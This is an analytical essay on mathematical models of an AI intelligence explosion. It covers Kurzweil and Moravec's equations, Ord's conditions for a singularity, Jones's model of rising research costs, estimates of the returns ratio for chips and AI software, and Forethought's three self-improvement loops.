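Sandberg questions the assumption that spending on computers grows at a steady rate regardless of knowledge. Knowledge contributes to the economic growth that pays for computers, and people buy more computers when computers can do more. He argues that if spending depends on knowledge, the model behaves like the equations with a growth exponent above 1 and again produces a singularity.

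Suppose N is proportional to W^b, where b measures how strongly spending responds to knowledge. The equation becomes W' = kW^(1+b), which has a singularity for every positive b. If knowledge is doubling every two years at the start, the singularity arrives after 2.9 years with b = 1, where doubling knowledge doubles spending. It arrives after 29 years with b = 0.1 and after 290 years with b = 0.01.

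Sandberg's claim that any positive feedback from knowledge to spending would produce a singularity is slightly too strong. If spending grows only with the logarithm of knowledge, the equation is W' = kW ln W, which has no singularity. Spending also can't exceed the whole economy. If it rises to a fixed share of the economy and the economy's growth rate does not rise, Kurzweil's version is a reasonable description again.

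But I find it hard to defend steady spending as a law. Purchases of AI chips have recently grown much faster than the economy, presumably because of what AI systems can now do. That supports Sandberg for now, although purchases can't outgrow the economy for very long.

### The exchange of 2003

Kurzweil discussed the mathematics with Vinge and Moravec in 2003. According to Sandberg, who quotes from the exchange, Kurzweil thought it difficult to justify a rate of increase proportional to knowledge (W) raised to a power greater than 1. He found it easier to justify W multiplied by its logarithm.

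His example was the internet. Kurzweil thought that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so the total value of a network with n users is proportional to n log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n², which Kurzweil considered an overstatement.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* applies this idea to knowledge, with the equation

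W' = W + W ln W.

Substituting u = ln W turns the equation into u' = 1 + u. If W starts at 1, then u = exp(t) − 1 and W = exp(exp(t) − 1), which is a double exponential. The appendix leaves out the −1, which changes W only by a constant factor. Moravec solved the same equation in October 2003, after the three had discussed exponents between 1 and 2.

The equation no longer depends on spending, so it avoids Sandberg's objection. But the argument for it is weak, because Kurzweil does not show that the value of a network to its users follows the same rule as the rate at which existing knowledge leads to new knowledge. The result also depends on the second factor being exactly a logarithm. W log W never produces a singularity, but replacing log W with W^0.05 always does. Real data about the value of networks could not distinguish the two, since from a million users to a billion, log n grows by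 50% and n^0.05 grows by 41%.

Kurzweil's other reason, which seems to have carried more weight with him, was that he did not see how a finite world could yield "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing", as Ord reports. That is a good reason to think that a singular model must fail somewhere, but it doesn't favour the double exponential, which also passes every finite level, only later. If matter and energy limit what we can know, they rule out both curves in the long run. Defenders of the singular models already accept that their equations stop applying before growth becomes infinite.

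Ord adds that some measures could become infinite in a finite world without anything strange happening. One example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. If a machine's error rate falls to zero on some date, this measure becomes infinite, while the share of correct answers only reaches 100%. Ord compares this to a singularity in physics that disappears with a change of coordinates. The argument does little to show that the hardware loop could reach a singularity, since an infinite number of calculations per second would be infinite by any reasonable measure.

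### The condition for a singularity

Kurzweil and Moravec found particular equations on either side of the border. Ord gives a general test. Let A be any measure of capability, such as computing speed, and suppose that it improves at a rate that depends only on its present level:

dA/dt = f(A).

A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the small gains from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

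t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

Capability becomes infinite, at time t*, if and only if this integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The test also requires f(A) to stay above zero at every level of capability, because progress would stop at any level where it reached zero.

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, so the singularity comes after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, the integral up to a level A is ln A, which grows without limit, so growth is exponential. If f(A) = A ln A, the integral is ln(ln A), apart from a constant, which also grows without limit but extremely slowly. Starting from A = 10, capability takes 2.3 units of time to reach 10^10, another 2.3 to reach 10^100 and another 2.3 to reach 10^1000. Each further tenfold increase in the number of zeros takes equally long, so capability never becomes infinite in a finite time.

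The exact shape of f determines how growth is spread over time. If f(A) = A(log A)², capability reaches a singularity and eventually outpaces every hyperbola, but less of the growth happens in the final moment. If f(A) = exp(A), capability lags behind any hyperbola for almost the whole period and catches up at the very end.

If f(A) is a power of A, growth cannot fall between the exponential and singular cases, because every exponent above 1 gives a singularity. Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case of that equation, since it requires an exponent of exactly 1. Ord points out that this description assumes the power law. Suppose instead that A is the number of AI researchers and that each one's productivity grows with the logarithm of their number, because they benefit a little from one another's work. Then f(A) is proportional to A log A, and growth accelerates without a singularity.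 Kurzweil had already made the same argument, though Ord learned this only afterwards. But Ord considers the range between the two cases narrow, because duplicated work or increasingly scarce ideas could easily push growth out of it.

Kurzweil and Moravec disagree about more than how to measure knowledge, which has no natural unit. For any given history of computing speed, Moravec's W is essentially the logarithm of Kurzweil's. Ord shows that taking a logarithm can turn super-exponential growth into something slower but can't remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. The models also differ when both are written in terms of V. When computers do all the research and spending is constant, Kurzweil's equations make V' proportional to V, and Moravec's make it proportional to V².

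### The time each turn takes

The equations so far assume that an improvement helps to produce the next one immediately. In practice, someone has to design, build and install a better machine before it can contribute to research. Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with a series of steps. If Aₙ is the capability after n turns of the loop, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

With f(A) = A² again and a starting value of 1, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The differential equation with the same f reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each turn takes one unit, the series of steps has only reached 2 by then. The series still grows doubly exponentially, but it has no singularity, and no choice of f can produce one, because only finitely many turns happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

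The same reasoning works if the turns vary in length but never get shorter than some minimum. Even a minimum of one second would rule out a singularity, although growth could still be far faster than anything in the table of growth curves at the start. Growth can also be faster than exponential with such a minimum. In the series above, every turn takes the same time, but capability is multiplied by 2, then 3, then 7, then 43.

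Chip companies develop several generations at once, so improvements arrive continuously rather than in separate steps. Ord covers this case with an equation in which the rate of improvement today depends on capability at some earlier time, dA/dt = f(A(t − T)). If the delay T is fixed, progress over the next period of length T depends only on levels that capability has already reached. Those levels are finite, so capability is still finite at the end of the period, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.

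Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found a similar limit in a separate model of AI research in general, which includes a delay. The limit depends on a reproduction number, R, which is the strength with which an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones. Adding researchers or computers can speed this up, but over one development cycle the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of R. With R = 2 and a two-year cycle, for example, the effect can't double in less than two years, however much research the additional computers do. Burtsev's result applies to small changes around an existing path of growth, so it is less general than Ord's, but it also quantifies the limit.

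A singularity becomes possible again if the turns keep getting shorter. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth turn, and ΔAₙ the gain in capability from it. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- The sum of all the generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradox has a runner complete infinitely many stages in a finite time.
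- The sum of all the gains, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + …, is infinite. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many turns finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never exceeds that sum, even after infinitely many turns. If the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many turns are complete by the date T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, and capability passes any given finite level before then.

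Yudkowsky's series satisfies both, since its generation times add up to four years and speed doubles each time. The theorem also helps explain why Moravec found that a linear improvement in speed is too slow for a singularity and a quadratic one is fast enough. Suppose all the work in each turn speeds up with the machines. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the turns take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on units of time, and their sum grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, the turns take 1, ¼, ⅑, 1/16 and so on, and their sum is about 1.64.

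Large gains can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. They can help indirectly if a more capable machine also shortens the next generation, but that is a separate assumption. In the hardware loop, it depends on how much of each generation is spent thinking. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, also notes that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next.

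### Enormous gains and tiny ones

Ord illustrates the theorem with two imaginary loops. In the first, each turn multiplies capability, A, by 2^A, an enormous gain, and the nth turn takes 1/n units of time. In the second, the nth turn adds only 1/n to capability and takes 1/n^1.01 units of time. Both loops start at A = 1 in the table.

| | Enormous gains | Tiny gains |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by the nth turn | 1/n | 1/n^1.01 |
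| Time for the first 4 turns | 2.08 | 2.07 |
| Capability after 4 turns | about 10^620 | 3.1 |
| Time for the first million turns | 14.4 | 13.5 |
| Time for all the turns | infinite | 100.6 |
| Singularity | no | yes |

With enormous gains, capability goes from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits. But the total time taken, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, has no limit. It grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of turns, so about 10^43 turns are complete after 100 units of time. Capability is still finite at that point, though far too large to write down.

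With tiny gains, the generation times are only slightly shorter, but they add up to 100.6. The sum of the gains, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit, so capability becomes infinite at that date.

Ord uses the comparison to show that a tiny difference in generation times can outweigh a radical difference in gains. This is true of whether a singularity occurs, but the loop without one is more dramatic. It passes a capability of 460 on its third turn, while the loop with tiny gains has only reached about that level one unit of time before its singularity. The loop without a singularity is therefore a much greater concern for what a hardware loop might do within a few years.

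The theorem answers a mathematical question clearly, but it is a poor guide to how fast growth will be. Ord recognizes part of this problem, since the theorem classifies growth by what happens in the limit and real growth will probably depart from any such model at some finite level. Ord hopes the division will still be useful in practice but says this is not guaranteed.

It is also impossible to tell from a limited period of data which kind of growth is under way. Suppose some measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. The growth is accelerating, and if we assumed a power law we would infer a singularity. But if the pattern continues, capability grows only as exp(0.05t²), with t in months, which has no singularity. Kurzweil's essay gave this type of curve by mistake. Ord accepts that a measured growth exponent above 1 is some evidence for a coming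 explosion, but wants researchers to track generation times as well. This is good advice for the hardware loop, because chip companies announce when a process enters production and customers know when they receive the chips.

### From human speed to a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. The loops through which AI could improve AI research differ in length. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography might take decades, designing a better training method might take months, and rewriting the software around an AI model might take seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes research better, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same. The slower loops can speed up a lot, but each probably has a minimum length.

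What happens at the minimum depends on the gains. If every turn adds the same amount, growth settles into a straight line. If every turn multiplies capability by the same factor, which Ord finds quite plausible, it settles into an exponential. In that case Ord expects an explosion to pass through these phases:

1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human researchers.
2. AI takes over more and more of the research and shortens the generation time. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
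3. AI does all of the research, and the generation time has reached its minimum. Growth is exponential again, with a much shorter doubling time.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off. The whole curve turns out to be S-shaped.

Growth is super-exponential only in the second phase, and the acceleration would already be weakening towards the end of that phase, as the generation time approaches its minimum. A model with a singularity might describe the first part of the phase very well and then predict far too much growth.

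The length of the minimum matters a great deal. Suppose, as in Yudkowsky's argument, that each turn doubles computing speed, the first turn takes two years, and the researchers run on the newest machines. But suppose also that a fixed part of each turn doesn't get shorter, however fast the researchers think. The table gives the number of complete doublings for several lengths of the fixed part, which I chose only as illustrations.

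| Fixed part of each turn | Doublings after 4 years | Doublings after 10 years | Eventual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 | 315 | 1 week |
| 3 months | 3 | 26 | 3 months |
| 1 year | 2 | 8 | 1 year |
| 2 years (the whole turn) | 2 | 5 | 2 years |

If the fixed part of each turn is three months, the turns take 24, 13.5, 8.3, 5.6 and 4.3 months, and so on. Ord's second phase is then nearly over after about five years, and computing speed grows 16-fold every year from then on. After ten years, computers are 67 million times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times at the old pace. If the fixed part is one year, computing speed grows only 256-fold in ten years.

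In the top row, 315 doublings would multiply speed by about 10^95. Speed would surely hit some ceiling long before that, and Ord's fourth phase would begin within the ten years. If the minimum is that short, the limits of physics probably matter more than the generation time, but if it is a year or more, the loop may never amount to an explosion in any ordinary sense.

Like people who expect the loop to run away, Kurzweil and Ord think growth could be extremely fast, but they deny that the model becomes infinite at any date. Under Kurzweil's fitted formula, $1,000 would buy as much computation as ten billion human brains by 2049. Ord stresses that progress could be dangerously fast even without acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and the shape of the curve stayed the same, a decade of progress at the human pace would happen every year.

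## The view that rising research costs slow the loop

Yudkowsky's series assumes that every doubling of computing speed takes two years of the researchers' own time. In most fields, though, each improvement takes more research than the one before. Suppose the second doubling takes four years of the researchers' time, the third takes eight, and so on. Since the researchers' speed also doubles each time, every doubling still takes two calendar years. If the work grows faster than the researchers' speed, progress slows even though the researchers keep speeding up. The loop therefore accelerates only if the work per doubling grows more slowly than their speed, and economists have data on how fast that work has grown.

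### Jones's model of ideas

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard equation for rising research costs in 1995. In the form that Ord uses, it is

A' = δL^λA^(1−β).

Here A is the level of a technology, which in the hardware loop is computing speed V. L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ reflects how productive each one is.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". Two teams may work on the same idea without knowing it, and larger projects need more coordination. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.68 if λ is ¾.

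The exponent β accounts for fishing out, the exhaustion of easy ideas. If β is 0, a team of constant size keeps improving the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the percentage shrinks as the technology improves, and each doubling takes the team 2^β times as long as the last. The example at the start of this section, where each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, has β = 1.

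Moravec's equations are special cases of this one, with λ = 1. His V = exp(W) corresponds to β = 0, V = W² to β = ½, and V = W to β = 1. He had therefore already allowed for rising research costs. People who expect the loop to run away can accept Jones's equation, but they disagree with the sceptics about the values of its parameters.

Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, A'/A = δL^λA^(−β). For growth to stay steady while the technology improves, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L. The ratio λ/β is called the returns ratio, r. If growth has been steady, we can find r by dividing the number of doublings of output by the number of doublings of research input, without knowing λ or β separately.

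### Thorstad's fishing pond

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the exhaustion of ideas as part of a philosophical argument against the hypothesis that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but objects to the assumption that growth will be extremely fast and stay that way while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered.

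Thorstad reports that many social scientists think nearly all research eventually gets harder, like fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish bite within minutes, but the rest are warier and live deeper, so later catches take hours, then days or weeks. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet crop yield growth fell by 15%.

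Thorstad argues that fishing out would affect machines too, because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". A better researcher still finds the easiest discoveries first and then has to go on to harder ones. Thorstad accepts that machines have one advantage, because unlike human researchers, they don't struggle to master an ever larger stock of existing knowledge.

Thorstad also thinks that the best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis do not meet this objection. Chalmers relies on the premise that more intelligent designers are at least proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. In support, he argues that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing,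 when nobody had yet found the easy ideas, so it can't show that the premise holds through many later rounds of improvement.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, calculates how fast AI improves by dividing the design effort that goes into it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. He gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, once someone has emulated a human brain on a computer, engineers could quickly simplify the emulation to make it run faster. Thorstad finds this plausible for the first few improvements but sees no reason to expect recalcitrance to stay low for long enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

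Another objection is that intelligence may rise much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scale, since chess ratings are logarithmic and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. The objection also matters more for Good's argument than for the hardware loop, which doesn't need cleverer researchers.

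The fishing-out argument, that discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones are used up, applies to the hardware loop. It is a good reason to expect β to be above zero, but the loop slows down only if β is larger than λ.

### The research behind Moore's law

The best-known evidence on the size of β comes from computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of computer chips in two years as it did in the early 1970s. (Jones is the author of the equation above.)

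"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity, which is the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Research productivity would stay constant if ideas did not get harder to find. For the growth rate, the paper assumes Moore's law held steadily from 1971 to 2014, at 35% a year compounded continuously, which means a doubling every two years.

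In the working paper of the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 chip companies, such as Intel, Fairchild and Samsung, and 11 makers of chip equipment. They counted researchers by dividing this total by the average income of men with a college degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold while chip density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

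These figures imply that β is about 0.2 for Moore's law, if λ is 1. Each doubling then takes about 15% more research than the last, and these increases compound. If the industry had kept its workforce at the 1971 level, the equation predicts that density would have increased by a factor of about 1,000 by 2014, instead of about 3 million, and that a doubling would by then have taken eight years.

The strongest form of the sceptics' case is that Moore's law looked like a regular exponential only because companies kept hiring more researchers, and they can't multiply the number of human researchers by 18 every four decades forever. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

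The factor of 18 depends on whose research is counted. The narrowest count, which weights each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, gives a factor of 8. One of the broader counts gives 26, and Intel and AMD alone give 352. The last figure is probably misleading because it mostly reflects Intel's growth from a very small company, with only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, into a very large one.

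The blog Nintil objects to adding up the research spending of such different companies, since some of them may never have made a chip that advanced Moore's law. It also suggests that some companies may have become worse at research. Intel spent by far the most of any company in the data, yet TSMC, which spent much less, now makes the most advanced chips. If Nintil is right, the factor of 18 exaggerates how quickly new improvements are getting harder to find.

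### Putting machines in the equation

Suppose that a fixed number of computers, N, do all the research instead of people. Their total labour L is then NV, and Jones's equation becomes

V' = δN^λV^(1+λ−β).

Ord describes the same substitution for AI software. The growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β, so the loop accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write λ − β as β(r − 1), which gives p = 1 + β(r − 1). The returns ratio therefore determines whether p is above 1, but how far above 1 also depends on β. With r = 5, p is 1.8 if β is 0.2 and 1.4 if β is 0.1.

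We can calculate the returns ratio, r, from the sceptics' own statistic. Research rose 18-fold over 43 years, which is about 4.2 doublings, while density doubled about 21 times. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. Using the narrowest count of research spending raises r to about 7, and using the figure for Intel and AMD alone lowers it to 2.5. For r to be 1, research effort would have had to grow about three millionfold, as much as density did.

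Forethought reports a matching estimate using a different measure of output. Historically, each doubling of all inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar.

So the same number supports both sides, because it implies that a fixed human workforce would have slowed down considerably and that a workforce growing in proportion to computing speed would have accelerated. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, an early blog post, called the pessimistic reading odd for a related reason. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and the post considered it unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million took 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two.

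Thorstad correctly warns that even a small fall in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles, but the speed of the machines compounds too. With β = 0.2, a doubling takes 16 times as much work after 20 doublings, but by then the researchers think a million times faster. The doubling times in Yudkowsky's series become 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38, ... years instead of 2, 1, ½, ¼, ... years. They add up to 4.7 years instead of four, so research that gets harder at the historical rate would delay the singularity by about eight months.

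The series involves no duplicated effort because the same researchers think faster. If the extra computing power were used to add researchers instead, λ would probably be below 1 and the acceleration weaker. Adjusting for this would not change the historical estimate of r, which already includes whatever duplication occurred.

Moore's law is also unusual because ideas ran out more slowly for chips than for most other technologies. By Bloom and colleagues' estimates, β is 3.4 for the US economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields, which gives returns ratios of about 0.3 and 0.2. A loop with returns like these would die out. Of the technologies in their table, only cotton has a lower estimate of β than chips, and another estimate for cotton is much higher. Research productivity fell so fast for chips because the industry increased its research so much. Thorstad's examples of drugs and crops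 are therefore poor guides to computing.

The returns ratio r matters even if a fixed delay rules out a singularity. Li and colleagues show that the logarithm of capability then grows by a factor of r every delay period in the long run. If one machine were ten doublings ahead of today's, the machine one delay later would be about 50 doublings ahead with r = 5, but only 14 with r = 1.4.

### Inputs that don't speed up

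The calculation has a serious weakness, because Bloom and colleagues counted spending, which paid for equipment and materials as well as labour. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that r is lower if only labour increases. Faster computers would supply more thinking but not more test wafers or electron microscopes.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) use a simple correction for this problem. They assume that research input is a product of labour (thinking) and capital, each raised to a power equal to its share of the total. If labour's share is s and capital stays fixed, r falls to s times its original value. The hardware loop would then accelerate as long as labour's share is more than a fifth.

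The correction has a much larger effect on the speed of the loop. The next table shows this effect when the first doubling takes two years, β = 0.2, and there is no minimum generation time.

| Share of research input that speeds up with the machines | Returns ratio r | Time for ten doublings | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 4.7 years | 4.7 years |
| Half | 2.5 | 9.3 years | 10.7 years |
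| A third | 1.7 | 14 years | 23 years |
| A fifth | 1 | 20 years | never |
| None | 0 | 40 years | never |

If a third of research input speeds up, r is still well above 1, but ten doublings take 14 years, compared with 20 at the old pace of Moore's law. Growth this slow would hardly count as an explosion in its first decade, so r above 1 is weaker support for the argument than it first appears. However, the table holds capital fixed for decades, while chip companies would presumably keep buying equipment, especially if doing so had become more profitable.

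Forethought agrees that the figure of 5 must be lowered when only thinking increases, and as hardware approaches physical limits. It still thinks each doubling of input will probably yield more than one doubling of output. This seems reasonable for the current hardware loop, but nobody in this debate appears to have a good estimate of labour's share in chip research.

The correction may also be too generous, since it lets extra thinking make up for any shortage of equipment. Economists use a more general formula in which the two inputs can be harder to substitute for each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which AI research has a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, and adding any number of researchers never makes progress more than about 32 times as fast.

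If a fixed supply of factories and test wafers put the same ceiling on chip research, a doubling that used to take two years could take about three weeks. The acceleration would then stop, because each further doubling would again need about 15% more work with no additional speed to compensate. Doubling times would slowly lengthen.

The evidence on how well thinking can replace experiments is limited, even for AI software. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily the companies could substitute researchers for computing power, but two versions of their model produced opposite results. According to Chan and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the available data suggest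 that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates for AI software

Most recent estimates of r concern AI software, where a better method can spread without new chips. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured output by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, and input by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty. The 90% interval for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, while the intervals for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, extend below 1.

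Chan and colleagues average the results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, assuming AI does all of the research and nothing else slows progress.

A λ of 1.40 is strange because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. Larger research communities may have some such advantage, but more likely the data can't separate λ from β very well. If we cap λ at 1 and keep the same ratio of λ to β, β becomes 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

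Ho and Whitfill are critical of their own estimates. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", which came from computer vision. The estimates rely on the assumption that software has improved at a constant rate. Economists also designed Jones's equation for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and it has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough researchers, it would give unlimited progress in five minutes, although they would actually have to wait for experiments to finish.

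Ho and Whitfill's second method uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew at about 1.3 a year and staff at about 0.85, where 0.69 means a doubling every year. With weights of two thirds for computing and one third for staff, total research input grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r is just below 1. They then apply their correction for capital. If only a third of research input is labour, all their estimates fall to a third of their original values, and all are then below 1.

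| Technology | Research input counted | r |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, 1971–2014 | Spending on chip research, from Bloom and colleagues | 5 (2.5 to 7) |
| Computing power per dollar | All inputs to hardware research, from Forethought | about 5 |
| AI software, three fields | Published papers, from Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| AI software, 2022–2025 | Staff and computing power at OpenAI, from Ho and Whitfill | about 1 |
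| AI software, with adjustments | Researchers' thinking, from Forethought | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | Investment in research and other ideas, from Bloom and colleagues | 0.3 |

These estimates for software could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from larger machines, which would make the estimates too high. They may be too low because most of them exclude improvements made after a model's initial training, and because a thousand mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

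Cutting hardware's returns ratio to a third would leave it at about 1.7, still enough for the loop to accelerate, whereas the same cut would stop the software loop from accelerating. Rising research costs are therefore a better argument against a software explosion than against a hardware one, even though each cycle of the software loop takes far less time. Ho and Whitfill think we would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis of old data. For example, companies could give groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and see how much each group discovers. A comparable experiment on chip research would cost more.

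### Whether the returns will last

Thorstad's reply to Chalmers also applies to the returns ratio. A value of 5 is based on far more than the single comparison with Turing, but it still describes one stretch of history and can't show that the next twenty doublings will take as little research. Chan and colleagues are surely right that r must eventually fall below 1, if only because of physical limits. After that, progress slows even if machines do all the research.

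This may already be happening for transistor density. At the rate TSMC promises for its next full generation, density would take eight to ten years to double. If research spending still doubles about every ten years, as it did up to 2014, r is now between 1 and 1.3, and any reasonable correction for capital would push it below 1. This is a better argument for the sceptics than the famous factor of 18, because it uses recent progress.

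But density is only one way to get faster computers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has been doubling every 1.7 years. Assuming the same growth in research spending, that gives a returns ratio of about 6. Neither figure is reliable, since research spending may have grown much faster in the recent boom. Still, they show that the effect of rising research costs depends on whether designers and packaging engineers can keep finding improvements that don't require smaller transistors.

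Kurzweil would reply that a new technology takes over whenever an old one runs out. Bloom and colleagues tested a general version of this reply, that research might get harder within every product line while the economy as a whole escapes the problem by inventing new ones. They found no sign of this in the US, where research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Computing did better than the economy as a whole through several changes of technology, so the general result doesn't rule out another successful change, but it makes one less safe to assume.

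The Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies, is an example of how returns on a single problem can fall. The direct method takes about n² steps for n data points. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n.

If n is one million, the direct method needs a trillion steps and the fast one about 20 million, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors. This one improvement therefore cut the number of steps by a factor of about 50,000. All later improvements together can cut it by at most another factor of about 20, because any method has to read the million data points.

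A single case can show that the largest gain may come early and leave little room for later ones. We can't calculate r from it, because we would also need to know how much research each improvement took, and because progress in computing comes from work on many problems at once. The case also only partly supports Thorstad. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss found a fast method in about 1805, but it remained almost unknown until after Cooley and Tukey found it again, so part of the difficulty lay with the researchers rather than the problem.

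## The view that hardware is one loop of three and follows software

Many recent writers expect AI to speed up progress in software first, even though past research has yielded greater returns in chips than in AI software. A company can use a better training method in the next model it trains, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill developed this view in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a March 2025 Forethought paper. They think AI could improve itself through software, chip technology or chip production, probably in that order.

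### How each loop works

In the software loop, AI systems improve training methods, data and the techniques used on a model after its initial training. The resulting systems are more capable or need less computing power, so they can do more research. The loop closes fully when AI does all the work of AI researchers, for example the work of OpenAI's whole technical staff.

In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. To do this, AI has to take over the research and design work at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines. The number of factories can stay the same because each chip does more. This is the hardware loop that Solomonoff and Moravec had in mind.

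In the chip production loop, AI makes more chips rather than better ones. Robots mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the factories, so AI has to replace manual workers as well as researchers. This loop can run without new knowledge, since robots can build more robots and factories of the same kind. Moravec's case V = W² combined the last two loops, since it had more computers as well as better ones.

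Forethought's definition of chip technology covers only mental work, which makes the loop easier to automate. AI could do all the research while people went on handling wafers and repairing equipment.

### Why software probably comes first

AI research happens almost entirely on computers. AI companies can record their own researchers at work and use the records as training data. They also have a strong incentive to start with software, because it gives them the quickest improvements.

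Chip research is harder to automate. Much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices, and these people don't work at AI companies. The tasks are more varied, and engineers often need a physical experiment to test a new idea. Chip production comes last because it involves many kinds of physical work, and robotics has progressed slowly compared with the rest of AI.

Events since 2025 support the first part of this order. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. These figures measure activity, and progress may not have sped up in proportion. Li and colleagues make the same point about OpenAI, where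 AI agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August.

The loops will probably overlap. AI already helps design chips. A factory can often start printing a new design without delay, but engineers have to build and install an improved lithography machine before the factory can use it. Forethought expects each loop to keep running when the next one starts.

### The chances of acceleration

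Once AI does all the work in a loop, progress accelerates if the loop's returns ratio r is above 1. Forethought gives these probabilities:

| Loops that AI has taken over | Probability that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% |
| Chip production | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

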